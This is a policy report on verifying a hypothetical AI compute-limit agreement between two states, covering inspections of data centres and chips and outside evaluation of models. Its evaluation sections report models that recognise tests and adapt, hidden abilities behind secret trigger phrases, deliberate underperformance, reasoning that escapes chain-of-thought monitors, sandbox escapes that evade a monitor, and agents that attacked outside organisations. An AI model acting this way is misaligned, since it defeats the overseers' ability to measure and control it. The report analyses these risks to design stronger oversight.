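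Inspectors must do more than count boxes and read labels. In the case against a co-founder of Super Micro, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas that the defendants allegedly displayed for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, after sending the real servers to China. Before an inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers to the dummies. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them, but B could certainly stage a display at least as convincing.

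Inspectors should first disconnect the server from the network, because otherwise an empty box could forward the tests to a real chip elsewhere. They should then switch on each selected chip, have it sign a new random number with its secret key, and time it on a calculation that only a chip of that type could finish so quickly.

### Cables, power, seals and cameras

The inspectors then compare the cabling with B's plan. They check that every connection to the outside passes through a tap, which means looking under floors, above ceilings and in the neighbouring rooms.

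Inspectors could roughly check for undeclared chips by comparing the building's power consumption with what the declared chips should use, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. They estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, so 1,000 extra chips would add 1.3 megawatts, or 1%. Ordinary changes in workload could easily hide so small an increase. The comparison would work better if B ran the same test job on all the declared chips while A read the meter. The comparison is harder in a building that mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers. The draft treaty therefore calls on states to keep unrelated computers elsewhere.

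Before leaving, the team fits numbered seals to server covers, cable ducts and the boxes that hold the taps. It also installs its own cameras, aimed at the chips, to record anyone who removes, adds or alters one. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have surveillance footage of the men preparing the dummy servers.

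Guards could also check what leaves the building. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A server fits in a small van and a chip fits in a bag, so guards at a data centre would have to search much smaller loads.

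### Interviews with staff

Inspectors can separately ask technicians, guards and engineers the same questions, such as how many servers failed last month, who worked on Sunday night and which halls were closed. They can check the answers against each other and the maintenance records for inconsistencies, which Baker and colleagues expect to be one way that violations come to light. B can coach its staff, but it would have to teach many people the same invented history in detail.

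Interviews also help people who want to report a violation. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government can physically or digitally block its employees from contacting a verifier, but regular interviews would bring the verifier to them. A should choose whom to interview and talk to many people in private, so that B cannot easily work out who revealed something.

If 20 of the building's 1,000 employees know about the forbidden run and A interviews 100 employees at random, it has an 88% chance of meeting at least one who knows. That person would still have to tell the truth, perhaps at great risk to their family. B would also try to keep the number who know well below 20. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that the technology could be abused. Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral settings and guarantees of safety, and think an interview programme could start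 within a year.

### Returning unannounced

A successful inspection shows only that the chips were in the data centre on that day. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* quotes a report by The Information about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek reportedly used thousands of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed inspection in data centres in other countries. The installations were then reportedly dismantled and the chips shipped to China. GeoComply sells location checks and so has an interest in such stories, but moving chips after an inspection requires no special skill.

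Inspectors can remedy this by returning without warning. If A makes an average of 12 visits a year at random times, it has a 98% chance of arriving during a 116-day run, but only about a one-in-three chance of arriving during a 12-day run. Any limit on the number of visits would lower these chances.

Surprise inspections also work better against moving chips than against misusing them. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. In that time, B would struggle to bring back and reinstall 10,000 chips, which fill 1,250 servers, but it could stop a forbidden job in minutes.

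### What a walk-through cannot show

Even inspectors who arrived during a forbidden training run might not recognise it. A server training a model looks the same as one answering users, with the same chips, cables and fans. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper notes that most chips used to run AI can also train it.

The inspectors could ask to see the activity logs, but B could have altered them. Wasil and colleagues list altered logs and hidden hardware as the main ways to evade a data-centre inspection. They think that to detect forbidden training, inspectors would probably need chips that record their own activity. Measuring power from outside has limits too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could tolerate 20% slower training if that made it look like inference.

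Inspectors can still protect the devices that monitor workloads. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that they visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. Checking for tampering would reveal fewer trade secrets than searching for forbidden jobs, and inspectors can actually complete it.

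### Accounting for chips like nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors rely on a form of bookkeeping called material accounting. The operator of a plant measures all the uranium and plutonium in a defined area and lists the type, amount, form and location of each item. At the next inventory, the inspectors compare the new total with the one they should find:

*M* = (*I*<sub>0</sub> + *R* − *S*) − *I*<sub>1</sub>

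Here *I*<sub>0</sub> is the old inventory, *R* is what has arrived since, *S* is what has left, and *I*<sub>1</sub> is the new inventory. *M* is the amount nobody can account for. If B's building had 100,000 chips, received 8,000 and sent 5,000 for destruction, it should now have 103,000. If the inspectors find 102,400, *M* is 600.

The method suits chips because they are scarce, come from few factories and can carry serial numbers. In one respect they are easier to account for than nuclear material. Uranium may be a powder, a gas or a solution, so even an honest operator's measurements always contain some error. Chips can be counted exactly, so *M* should be zero if a data centre's operator is honest.

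The opening balance is less certain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If B had that many unregistered chips, each as fast as an H100, it could complete the forbidden run in under three days while the records at every declared site still matched the chips there.

The comparison with nuclear material does not extend to how chips are used. Enriching uranium changes its composition, so inspectors who find highly enriched uranium in a plant that declared only low enrichment have physical evidence of a violation. A chip that trained a forbidden model is physically no different from one that answered questions. Turning stolen nuclear material into a weapon also takes time, which gives inspectors a chance to notice the loss. B can switch its chips to forbidden work immediately, without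 moving them, and *M* will remain zero.

Inspectors have to account for the hours the chips ran as well as the chips themselves. They cannot repeat a measurement of past computing the way they can reweigh a drum of uranium if they doubt the first result.

### Krawec's comparison of nuclear tools

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. They cover information that states provide, that the agency collects itself, and that comes from other sources. For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart that could monitor model development and one that could monitor computing. Krawec also considered how difficult the technology would be, whether several states would have to cooperate, who would be willing to introduce it, and whether this could happen within a year.

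Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail, each with a different rating:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research, leaks and hardware shipments | High | Independent researchers could build it without permission |
| Voluntary reports | Developers publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish some of this but must agree to do more |
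| Physical inventory list | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | A central body would need the power to demand it |

The ratings describe how easy each tool is to introduce. Ranking the tools by how likely they are to catch B would almost reverse the order. B decides what to report voluntarily and can keep a secret project out of the news, whereas an inventory commits it to a list that inspectors can check.

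Open sources are still a useful cross-check, and they take little staff time. The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and software tags each item by country and relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. For AI hardware, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* that Bloomberg traced one server rack in China to its manufacturer, Gigabyte. With a register of serial numbers, A could check whether such a rack was missing from a declared site.

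Krawec rates inventories low because there is no international authority. A national authority could begin sooner, for example with the register of exported chips that the Chip Security Act would allow.

### Managed access

B has good reasons to keep A's inspectors away from its screens, customer lists and network designs. Arms-control agreements deal with this through managed access, which lets the inspected state shield secrets during a visit if it helps the inspectors answer their questions in another way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state facing a surprise inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random.

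In B's data centre, the inspectors could select chips by serial number and wait at a test bench while B's technicians fetched them. Cameras would follow each chip from its rack to the bench, which would show only whether the chip had passed. B could switch off screens and cover customers' names, but could not cover seals, meters or the cables that leave the building. The draft treaty also forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site.

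Any cover can be used to hide something. If B screens off the ceiling to protect the design of its network, the screen would also hide a second cable. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what B may cover, and B could uncover a few sections that A picks at random.

These protections matter because inspections can look like espionage. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that US export rules require largely one-way transparency from foreign data centres. Applicants must disclose their business model, who rents their computers, and even the architecture of the models. Inspecting data centres on both sides would remove this imbalance, and managed access would reduce how much each side had to reveal.

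Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other operators may find this unfair. It would also make these sites the obvious place for B to put the forbidden run. A and B could reduce the danger by allowing each side at most 1,000 chips at such sites, too few for a run to reach the agreed limit within the chips' working life.

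### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart claim that more physical access can often replace missing technology. The claim is convincing for locating chips. They expect secure on-chip location checks to take at least two years, whereas inspectors could start counting within one. Inspectors would also be more precise, because they would know which room a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

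Inspectors can also help limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange during large-scale training, and a single group would take about 25 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This approach needs specialised network equipment, inspectors to check the cables and cameras to watch them, but no new AI chips, and nobody has to read B's code.

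Like a limit on cluster size, this would hinder B's large permitted training runs, so it suits only sites that B has declared for inference. Slow connections might also prevent legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that exchange less data could make the limit less effective.

For permitted training, access is a poorer substitute. Inspectors could read B's code, which Scher and Thiergart think would take one to two years to arrange, but B would expose some of its most valuable secrets. The inspectors would also need evidence that the chips ran that code, which they could get by repeating part of the work on a cluster that both sides trust. If no chips are secure enough for such a cluster, Scher and Thiergart suggest staffing it with people who have little contact with the outside world, so that A and B can rely on strict control of the staff instead of the security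 of the chips.

All this takes a large staff. Scher and colleagues point out that every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two resident inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Two inspectors for each would make 1,000, and keeping two on duty day and night would take about 5,000. The number needed could be lower, because many of these sites have no AI chips and states could move their chips into fewer buildings. It would still be far more than an office such as BIS could supply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

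MIRI's summary says that inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. That timeline is politically optimistic, given that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding, and that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War.

### Switching the machines off

A data centre is easiest to verify when its power is off. In a building that runs at 130 megawatts, 1,000 chips doing forbidden work add only 1% to the load. If the building is supposed to be off, the same chips draw 1.3 megawatts when the meter should read almost zero. A can detect this without seeing any code, and B cannot hide it by disguising training as something else.

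The inspectors have to check the backup generators as well as the grid connection, and could use thermal imaging to look for heat. If the building also contains ordinary servers, B can unplug only the AI chips. It could also take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table in front of a camera, because the chips cannot work without cooling and network equipment.

As a fallback, the draft treaty requires operators to switch chips off whenever the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors or approved devices must then continuously confirm that the chips stay off. This supports the strongest form of Scher and Thiergart's claim, since a shutdown can make up for almost any missing technology at a known site.

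A shutdown is also expensive. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion and last about three years, so B would lose roughly $1 billion of their value for every year they stood idle. Users would lose the services that ran on them, some of which may be critical. A shutdown is also easy to reverse. If B expelled the inspectors and restored the power, it could complete the forbidden run in about 12 days.

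## Inspectors who test the models

The agreement between A and B allows a run to go past 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if the model passes agreed tests for dangerous abilities just before that point. Counting chips and checking cables cannot show whether a model would pass, so A needs inspectors called evaluators, who test what a model can do, often on the developer's premises.

B would pause the run shortly before the limit and save the weights. Its staff would load them into an isolated cluster, where A's evaluators would test the model on tasks such as breaking into a copy of a company's network. Both sides would have agreed beforehand which score counts as dangerous. B would want short tests because 100,000 idle chips lose about $38 million in value in two weeks, though B could use them for permitted work during the tests.

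### Levels of access

What the evaluators can conclude depends on how much B lets them examine.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Set tasks and score the results | The model has an ability that it displayed |
| Visible reasoning | Read the steps the model writes before it answers | The model openly planned to hold back, or wrote down no such plan |
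| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further on chosen examples | A little extra training does not bring out the ability |
| Weights | Run the model without the developer's filters and measure its internal activity | The result belongs to this exact model and does not depend on the developer's servers |
| Training records | Examine the data, code and earlier versions | The developer kept to the computing limit and did not train on the test questions |

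Answers alone can prove that a model has an ability, but they are weak evidence that it lacks one. If the model refuses to attack the copied network, the evaluators cannot tell whether it lacks the skill, learned to refuse, or ran into a filter on B's server. They can also miss an ability that rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, the evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A criminal who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

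B could also train the model to fail unless a request contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, there are about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> possibilities, so evaluators could not find it by guessing.

Fine-tuning is a better way to expose a hidden ability. Training a model to refuse or fail usually leaves the skill in the weights, and a few correct examples can bring it back. A also learns from the result what a thief could do with the weights. But the evaluators need correct examples of dangerous work. After a long round of training, B could also fairly object that the evaluators had taught the model the skill.

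Evaluators with access to the weights can study the signals inside the network, although researchers understand only part of what these signals mean. To learn how B made the model, the evaluators would also need the training records. B could falsify these, so A would still have to check them by repeating samples of the training.

### From a clean test to a permitted model

If the evaluators find no dangerous ability, that shows compliance with the rule only if the tests drew out everything the model can do, the model did not behave differently because it recognised a test, and B goes on to use the model the evaluators tested.

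A model often does better with good tools, careful instructions and more time to reason. B's engineers know best how to get good results from their model, but they gain if the evaluators get poor ones. A test score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A could ask for B's internal results and compare them with the evaluators'. If B's staff got the model to complete 60% of the tasks and the evaluators managed only 30%, the tests were too weak. A safety margin would also help, such as setting the threshold at half the score both sides consider dangerous.

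Realistic tools make a test more informative but also more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access in a test of their hacking skills because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It could resume most of its work by 1 October. These restrictions are sensible, but an agent with fewer tools may reveal less of what it can do.

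A can compare hashes to check that B deploys the tested model, provided B does not control the computer that calculates them. The agreement allows B to continue training after the model passes, however, and the finished model would then differ from the tested one and probably be more capable. A could require a new test each time the computing used for training doubles, which would mean three more tests before the run reached 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. B would also have to report major new tools, since these can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

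### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may tailor its answers to the evaluators and behave differently with ordinary users. Unrealistic data or odd responses from simulated tools can reveal the test to the model.

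A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. The evaluators then observe misbehaviour at the rate

*o* = (1 − *a*)*m*

Here *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, and *m* is how often it misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real. If *m* is 5% and *a* is 90%, then *o* is 0.5%. The evaluators would need about 600 tests, instead of 60, for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the model recognises every test, they won't see the behaviour however many tests they run.

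B may not have intended any of this. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone teaching it to, so B may sincerely believe a misleading result. But B could also encourage this, for instance by training the model on A's old tests or giving all the evaluators' accounts similar names. The evaluators should write new tasks for each visit and mix them with real requests from B's records.

OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. A model is less likely to mistake real work for a test, so this evidence would be valuable to A. But the evaluators would have to work inside B's company for months to get it.

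### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can reveal that the model has recognised a test or plans to underperform deliberately. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

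*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. AISI's tests of unreleased models suggest that many of these properties are already weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning may also be able to work out that it is being tested without leaving any trace in its text, although solving a mathematics problem is not the same as deceiving an evaluator.

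Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to. This was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

In a separate experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach and do. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Overall, it refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI used a pre-release version without its normal safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated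 steps. The result is therefore better evidence of the risks of weak sandboxes and simple monitors than of how the released model behaves. AISI also found that models sometimes act differently when someone is monitoring them.

The decline seems to come from the same changes that make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that learn to predict text better in initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Later training that rewards good results, or that uses text from other models, can give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but OpenAI concludes that written reasoning will become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent.

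An agreement that gave A only answers and visible reasoning would therefore provide less assurance each year. To compensate, A would need access to fine-tuning, weights or training records, which developers guard more closely.

### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has a legal right to test models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a developer's documents are not enough, Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

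The first dispute over these powers concerns models that escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. Formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has already sent each company two requests for information. In the second, it asked how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU, and how the company had changed its risk assessments.

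The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, but lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official says the Commission does not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

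The official's argument covers a model that leaves the company, but not a dangerous model that stays inside it. A and B need rules that cover models still inside the company, because their agreed test takes place before release. If they relied on a law with this exemption, B could train a model past the limit and refuse to have it tested for as long as the work counted as research. The agreement would have to give evaluators access during training. A July bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would provide for federal oversight of both the development and deployment of advanced AI.

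### The White House accord

American developers have so far made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

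1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

An auditor could follow this scheme without testing a model, because the task is to assess the company's controls. Such an audit can be useful, since a company with good controls is more likely to notice a dangerous ability. But A would not learn from it whether B's model had one.

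The accord creates no legal duties and names no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He is also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports both the administration's position and that of Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. This change would matter a great deal for verification, because outsiders get no evidence from a report that goes only to the company.

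### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included such evaluators among five principles for a US law. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

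Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. In October it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

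The team's first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

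That list helps readers judge how much they must take on trust. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A would have the same problem with a report on B. Either A's own evaluators would have to see the evidence, or A would have to trust the judgement of those who did.

### Independence, pay and licences

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar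 ties might have to decline an audit.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. This is harder to fix than personal ties, because it would still be true if the evaluator knew nobody at the company. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome finding. METR's openness about the redactions is good evidence of its honesty, but it does not prevent Anthropic from dismissing METR.

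Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says in its update that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. The law it proposed in June 2026 would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the fee is itself a financial tie, and a developer could choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic therefore proposes a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers. This would remove most of the incentive to please the client, as long as developers did not control the ratings.

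A government could instead do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster than building a private industry from nothing, since there are only about five leading developers. The suggestion is part of a critique of an OpenAI plan that would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. B would have a strong incentive to agree to such a deadline and then answer the evaluators' requests slowly. The agreement between A and B should therefore keep the run paused until the tests are finished.

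The White House accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells such assessments and would probably benefit from formal accreditation, but the question is fair. A public body that licensed evaluators could require certain skills and exclude those who had written careless or dishonest reports. But strict licensing could also leave very few evaluators, because many people with the necessary skills have worked for the developers or have friends there. California passed the first US law on audit standards for AI in September.

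Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one evaluator. If two teams with different loyalties run the same test on the same weights and get the same score, their personal and financial ties matter less. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

### Secret tests and stolen weights

Evaluators have to keep their test questions secret, or B could train the model to answer them. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. This lets the companies under examination study a standard that the public can't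 see. A and B could instead publish the abilities they test and the passing scores, and keep only the questions secret.

Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Each copy given to an evaluator gives attackers another place to steal the weights. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in just over two hours. Evaluators with access to training records might also remember a valuable method after they leave, which no security device can prevent.

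A's evaluators do not need their own copy of the weights. They could send tests, fine-tuning data and measurement programs to B's isolated cluster and receive only the results, over a connection too slow to carry the weights out. B would have to let them inspect the cluster before the tests and keep it sealed during them, because B's staff could otherwise load a weaker model.

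## Who inspects, and whose hardware is trusted

Every check described so far assumes that B lets A's inspectors in and that both sides accept the equipment the inspectors use. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over inspections for a nuclear test ban from 1958 to 1963 and never agreed on them.

### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In 1958, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, supported by an organisation that could inspect if necessary (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Governments then argued for years about how many inspections to allow and who would control them.

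The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said three inspections a year would be enough and any more would amount to spying. In 1961 Soviet negotiators demanded a veto over inspections. They also wanted three people to run the worldwide detection system, because they did not expect a single administrator to be neutral.

A misunderstanding in late 1962 made matters worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had informally discussed the number of yearly inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving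 the Negative*, stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

The American and Soviet positions on test-ban inspections looked close enough to reconcile in early 1963. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March that the Americans had tacitly admitted that few inspections were necessary, and the Soviets that some might be. But the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the Soviet offer of two or three inspections. According to Kimball and Boese, he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon.

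The negotiators then agreed in only ten days on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect violations without inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But underground testing continued for three more decades, and Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible tests. Negotiators did not finish a complete ban until 1996, and it has not entered into force.

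### What a quota would let through

A and B could have the same argument. Suppose their agreement allows A a fixed number of surprise visits a year, and A spreads them at random over the year and over B's 17 buildings of 100,000 chips. If B runs the forbidden job in one building, the chance that at least one visit coincides with it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *d*/(365*k*))<sup>*q*</sup>

Here *d* is the length of the run in days, *k* is the number of buildings and *q* is the number of visits.

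| Visits a year | 116-day run, 1 building | 12-day run, 1 building | 116-day run, 17 buildings | 12-day run, 17 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 93% | 21% | 12% | 1.3% |

With 17 buildings, three visits and seven are both far too few, so the difference between them hardly matters. A would gain more from evidence of which building to inspect. If a power meter or network tap pointed to one building while the run was still going on, a single visit might be enough. Better seismometers would have reduced the need for inspections in the same way.

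Under a fixed quota, B also knows that once A has used its last visit, it can cheat safely until the new year. If the seven visits came at random times, at least 12 days would remain after the last one in 79% of years. A and B could avoid this by drawing lots every day, with a 7 in 365 chance of a visit. There would still be seven visits a year on average, but B would have to accept ten or more in about one year in six.

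If the two sides cannot agree on letting inspectors in, they may settle for a rule that can be checked without them, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did. They could, for example, limit the construction of large data centres, which is visible by satellite, and leave training inside existing ones unchecked. Such a rule might be worth having, but development would probably shift to whatever the rule did not cover.

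Daley considers an agreement less demanding than a cap. Each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. This would reduce the danger of surprise, and a state that expects to fall behind might welcome it, but a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to join. The comparison with nuclear tests is also weakest here, because one secret test would not have decided the Cold War, while A may believe that one secret training run could decide its competition with B.

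### Equipment from a rival

B has to consider what else the inspectors' equipment might do. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

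Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that they should not have any. China could not confirm this denial, since no laboratory can yet rule out a hidden function in a modern AI chip. Nvidia is now making its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign customers, which will probably make such denials less reassuring to Chinese officials.

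Americans have similar doubts about Chinese equipment. Chinascope's *Texas Bans the Use of Products of Multiple Chinese Companies* reports that the governor of Texas barred state employees from installing or using hardware, software and AI from certain Chinese companies on state devices and networks. The order concerns data protection in one state's offices, so it is only indirect evidence about AI chips. Still, officials who ban Chinese hardware from their offices are unlikely to accept a Huawei chip's signature as proof of what a Chinese data centre did.

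### Devices that both sides can examine

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use identical monitoring devices with a published design, as simple as possible, which engineers from both countries have examined and perhaps developed together. Both sides would oversee the manufacturing and take a random sample of the devices apart. For network taps, it could work like this:

1. Engineers from A and B approve a design and watch a factory make 2,000 taps.
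2. A and B each choose a secret random number and send the other side its hash.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and a public formula uses the sum to pick 300 taps for A's laboratory and 300 for B's.
4. The laboratories take their taps apart and compare them with the design.
5. A second draw assigns the other 1,400 taps to data centres in both countries.

If *a* and *b* are the two secret numbers and each lies between 0 and *N* − 1, the draw uses

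*s* = (*a* + *b*) mod *N*

which means the remainder after dividing the sum by *N*. As long as one side chooses at random, *s* is random too, and the hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. A side that expects a bad result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation.

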